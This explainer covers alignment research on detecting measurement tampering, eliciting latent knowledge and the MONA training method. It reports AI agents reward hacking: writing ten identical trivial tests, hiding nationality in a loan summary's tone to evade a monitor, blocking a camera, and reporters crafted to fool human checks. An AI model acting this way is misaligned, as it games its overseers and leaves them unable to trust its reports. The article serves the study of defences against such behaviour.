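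One dataset is a programming version of the vault. A short program may remove an object called "Diamond" from a list, and three printed results are supposed to show whether it is still there. Some programs alter the printing commands so that they always report a diamond. Another dataset has stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI system that must make a profit and may deceive the auditor instead. A third contains ordinary texts changed by chains of edits, and the fourth contains functions that pass their tests without being correct. For example, a function meant to add two numbers might return twice the first one, which passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

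The detectors had to separate *real positives*, where every measurement is positive and correct, from *fake positives*, where every measurement is positive but wrong. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would give 0.5. If three real positives are rated 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two fake ones are rated 0.6 and 0.3, the real one is rated higher in five of the six pairs, and the score is 0.83.

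The simplest detector learned only from the trusted part and relied on generalisation. A more elaborate one looked for failed tampering. If a program changes two of the printed results but not the third, the measurements disagree, which is evidence that something odd happened even when the truth is unknown. The detector learned to recognise the internal states that go with such disagreement, in the hope that successful tampering would produce similar ones.

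| Dataset | How far the detectors got |
|---|---|
| Diamond programs | four methods clearly beat the simple ones |
| Stories about profit | looking for failed tampering did best, but far from perfectly |
| Edited texts | looking for failed tampering beat the simple methods but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Functions and tests | no method came close to the ceiling, and the simple ones did better than most |

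The ceiling here is a detector trained on the true answers. According to the paper's summary, four methods came close to this ceiling on the diamond programs, but according to its main text, none did. On the stories, some detectors trained on the trusted part, where labels are reliable, scored well below 0.5 on the other cases, so they rated fake successes above real ones.

Searching for failed tampering also requires failed attempts to learn from. The last two datasets contain none that leave strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues consider a considerable weakness in the datasets' realism. An agent that tampered only when it was sure to succeed would leave no such evidence either.

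*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) uses probes to look for patterns in a model's internal activity that indicate the truth even when the model's answers are misleading. But Wen and colleagues found that a probe that catches deliberate sabotage can still miss the flaws in programs from a model that has learned to convince raters.

### Telling the two apart

Directly telling a translator from a simulator requires a case where people would be wrong but someone knows the truth. Average accuracy hides the difference. If people would judge 980 of 1,000 scenes correctly, the translator scores 100 per cent overall and the simulator scores 98 per cent, even though the simulator is wrong on all 20 scenes that people would misjudge.

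By this standard, the finding that larger students copy fewer of their supervisor's mistakes is evidence for translation, but it covers only mistakes made by small models. A better test would use human mistakes that a model could easily predict. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models, since adults could check the results. Even a perfect score would not rule out the reporter that checks all hundred known weaknesses, because adults can grade only what they understand.

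Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest comparing nearly identical scenes, which can provide evidence even when nobody knows the truth. For example, a thief might put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera in two scenes, and the screen might later tear in only one of them. A simulator reports a theft only in the scene with the tear. A person who notices that nothing else differs has grounds to distrust its answer for the scene where the screen stays intact. But a reporter could learn to give answers that pass every such comparison people can make. They suspect that there is always some way to cheat, though they call their argument "very far from watertight".

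Researchers can also examine what a reporter's answers depend on. The simulator gives the same answer whenever the actions and the video are the same, while the translator's answer changes with the predictor's information about the diamond. One entry in the Alignment Research Center's public competition therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample in which a reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find believable. Its answers would vary as much as the translator's but be no more accurate than the simulator's. To catch this reporter, researchers would have to check whether its answers change with the part of the predictor that represents the diamond, which they would first need some other way to find.

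## Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

If nobody can tell how a learner has generalised beyond the cases people can judge, a designer can try to keep it within those cases. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a training method for this called "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to take the action that scores best right now, and an overseer who looks further ahead supplies part of the score.

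The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want, though no single step would do so alone. For example, a robot might move a wardrobe, which looks harmless, so that it can then hide dust behind it. A chatbot, by contrast, can flatter its user in a single step.

### Two training targets

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s_i$ learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

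$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big]$$

The first term is the reward for this step. The second is the average total, discounted by γ, of all later rewards, from $r_{i+1}$ at the next step to $r_T$ at the last, if the agent then follows its policy π. Training therefore credits an action with all later rewards, including any the supervisor gives by mistake.

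MONA replaces the second term with a forecast:

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out.

Suppose a robot has two steps in which to clean a room, and the owner rates the result from the door. Vacuuming leaves a few crumbs in view. Sweeping the dust behind the wardrobe leaves the visible floor spotless, but the robot has to pull the wardrobe out first:

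| First step | Owner's forecast | Second step | Owner's rating | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the vacuum cleaner | 6 | Vacuum | 6 | 6 |
| Pull out the wardrobe | 5 | Sweep the dust behind it | 10 | −4 |

The forecast for moving the wardrobe is 5 because the owner expects the robot to vacuum anyway, after wasting some time. Neither first step earns an immediate reward. Ordinary training credits moving the wardrobe with 10 and fetching the vacuum cleaner with 6, so the robot learns to hide the dust. Adding the forecasts as extra rewards doesn't help, because the totals are then 15 and 12. Under MONA, the first step earns only its forecast, which is 5 for moving the wardrobe and 6 for fetching the vacuum cleaner, so the robot fetches the vacuum cleaner. This prevents the trick even though the owner doesn't suspect it, because the owner sees no point in moving the wardrobe.

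Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence the immediate result and reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step. If someone else has left the wardrobe pulled out, the robot will still sweep the dust behind it, because that now takes only one step.

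### Approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In *Abstract approval-direction*, on the website Arbital, he defines such an agent as one that picks the action *a* with the highest *V*(*a*), where *V*(*a*) measures how good the human operator would consider the action after reflection. He contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which picks the action that maximises a utility function *U*. According to Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, most work on AI safety had concentrated on goal-directed agents.

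Christiano expected judging actions by approval to bring most of the benefits of pursuing a goal, while being easier to define and more robust to errors. Whoever writes *U* has to value every possible future correctly in advance, whereas an operator who judges actions has a smaller task and can correct a bad judgement when the next action comes up. But a formal version of this approach would still have to define "the operator" and "after reflection". MONA uses an actual overseer's forecast, whether or not the overseer has reflected, and adds an immediate reward.

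### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the two language-model experiments, the MONA agent and the ordinary agent received the same feedback, so the only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of these tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted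 the list. Over ten runs of each kind, the ordinary agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent did better on tests that neither agent had written.

In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

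The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored nearly 1, although the monitor hardly ever penalised it. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily if the applicant was English rather than Welsh, and to reject applications with gloomy summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

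The third experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The camera ended the episode if it detected a box entering the hole, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one. An agent that first pushed a box in front of the camera could deliver both. Approval was based on how valuable each position would be to an ideal agent that delivered one box. The MONA agent never learned to block the camera, but agents that counted rewards over enough future steps did. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to look more than one step ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good results without cheating.

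This shows that removing the incentive works when the approval is excellent, but the designers could compute such approval only because they already had an ideal agent. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval from two simple classifiers, which predicted how likely each move was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating. The first two rows below come from the original researchers' published data for a neural-network version, and the third is Heath's best run with learned approval:

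| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs.

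### Why the tests were any good

In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, why the MONA agent had not written trivial tests too. If the rater looks only at validity and correctness, ten copies of an easy test score as well as ten varied ones. Training then favours neither, so the outcome depends on what the model already tends to write.

Lindner agreed that this tendency would matter, but thought the rater had probably also favoured thorough tests, despite its instructions. The team had not tried a reward for correctness alone. He considered the rater a fair model of a person, who would also find ten identical tests odd. That is plausible, but it means that MONA only removed the incentive to write bad tests, and the good ones depended on a preference that nobody had specified or measured.

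Filan raised a similar question about the loans. A summary might carry accidental traces of nationality even without any incentive to include them, and the second step rewards the agent for picking them up. Lindner guessed that the training had been too weak for this to happen, but said it might with stronger training.

### What the forecaster knows

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried giving each loan summary the reward that a fixed copy of the model earned when it used the summary to make a decision. The agent quickly learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, because the hints swayed the fixed copy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise against feedback based on consequences, including the simulated consequences that Liang and colleagues use to stop chatbots from misleading shoppers. They would rather rely on the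 overseer's foresight and deal with misleading single answers by other means.

A forecast can have the same flaw if the forecaster is good at predicting ratings. Suppose the owner asks other people to forecast how the cleaning will go:

| What the forecaster knows | Forecast for pulling out the wardrobe | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the trick | 5 | Fetches the vacuum cleaner |
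| The final rating will be 10, but not why | 10 | Pulls out the wardrobe |
| The whole trick | −4 | Fetches the vacuum cleaner |

So a better-informed forecaster can make things worse. Filan developed this point from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo against myopic training. Lindner accepted it but thought the middle row less likely than the other two. He could see it happening with prediction markets, where traders might bet on a high reward without caring how the agent gets it. Filan suggested it could also happen when the agent hands the job to a company or a program, and the overseer can tell that the target will be met but not how. Lindner replied that the overseer would then be approving the outcome in advance. He said a designer has to avoid this, but he had no general way to do so.

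An overseer's ordinary mistakes do less damage. In a discussion of their blog post, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah considered an agent that books a restaurant table. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on the wrong link, the agent wastes a step, and the overseer can approve going back on the next one. This assumes the agent can undo the step.

### How much fits into one step

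The designer decides what counts as a step. An agent that works on a research project for a day before anyone assesses it can prepare a trick in the morning and use it in the afternoon, all within one step. Lindner suggested that people might instead assess its approach after an hour. He would choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not recover from. Finding that length requires knowing what the agent can do, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that it may be short and hard to determine for highly superhuman systems.

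Agents can cheat even within a short step. In the programming experiment, they sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for length removed the incentive to do this, but only because the designers had thought to add it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step tricks are easier to detect because the agent has fewer options and less chance to lead people into unfamiliar situations. They offer no guarantee against multi-step tricks. Each step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer, or an agent with its own goals might choose a step that commits it to a plan, even though training never rewarded it for that.

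### Good plans that nobody foresees

In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say a MONA agent would have found it difficult, if not impossible, to learn this move, because no overseer would have predicted its value. Filan was less sure, since strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. He also thought many of the surprising openings computers have found make sense to people who play them forward about ten moves.

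An agent can still surpass its overseer, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. Lindner said he often recognises an excellent research proposal that he would not have come up with himself. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the return an expert would go on to get, the agent does at least as well as the expert. That return is the reward as the designer measures it, so the theorem doesn't protect against a faulty measure.

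The three experiments can't show how much is lost when an unforeseen plan is good, because in all of them the extra reward came from cheating. Suppose the robot discovers a first step that the owner forecasts at 5 but that leads to a final rating of 10. The plan's true value is 10 with probability *p*, and otherwise −4, the same as hiding the dust. An ordinary agent follows the plan, which is worth 14*p* − 4 on average, while a MONA agent vacuums, which is worth 6. Ordinary training is therefore better only if *p* is above 71 per cent. The owner can't estimate *p* from any number of final ratings, because the rating is 10 whether the plan is good or bad.

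Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for cases where designers distrust both the reward and their own ability to check what the agent does. In early 2025 they did not recommend it for existing systems, because they thought people could probably still detect and correct those systems' tricks before serious harm occurred. They made an exception for safety properties so important that even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. An ordinary agent trained against an imperfect monitor may learn to evade it, as the loan agent did, and the monitor then gives no warning.
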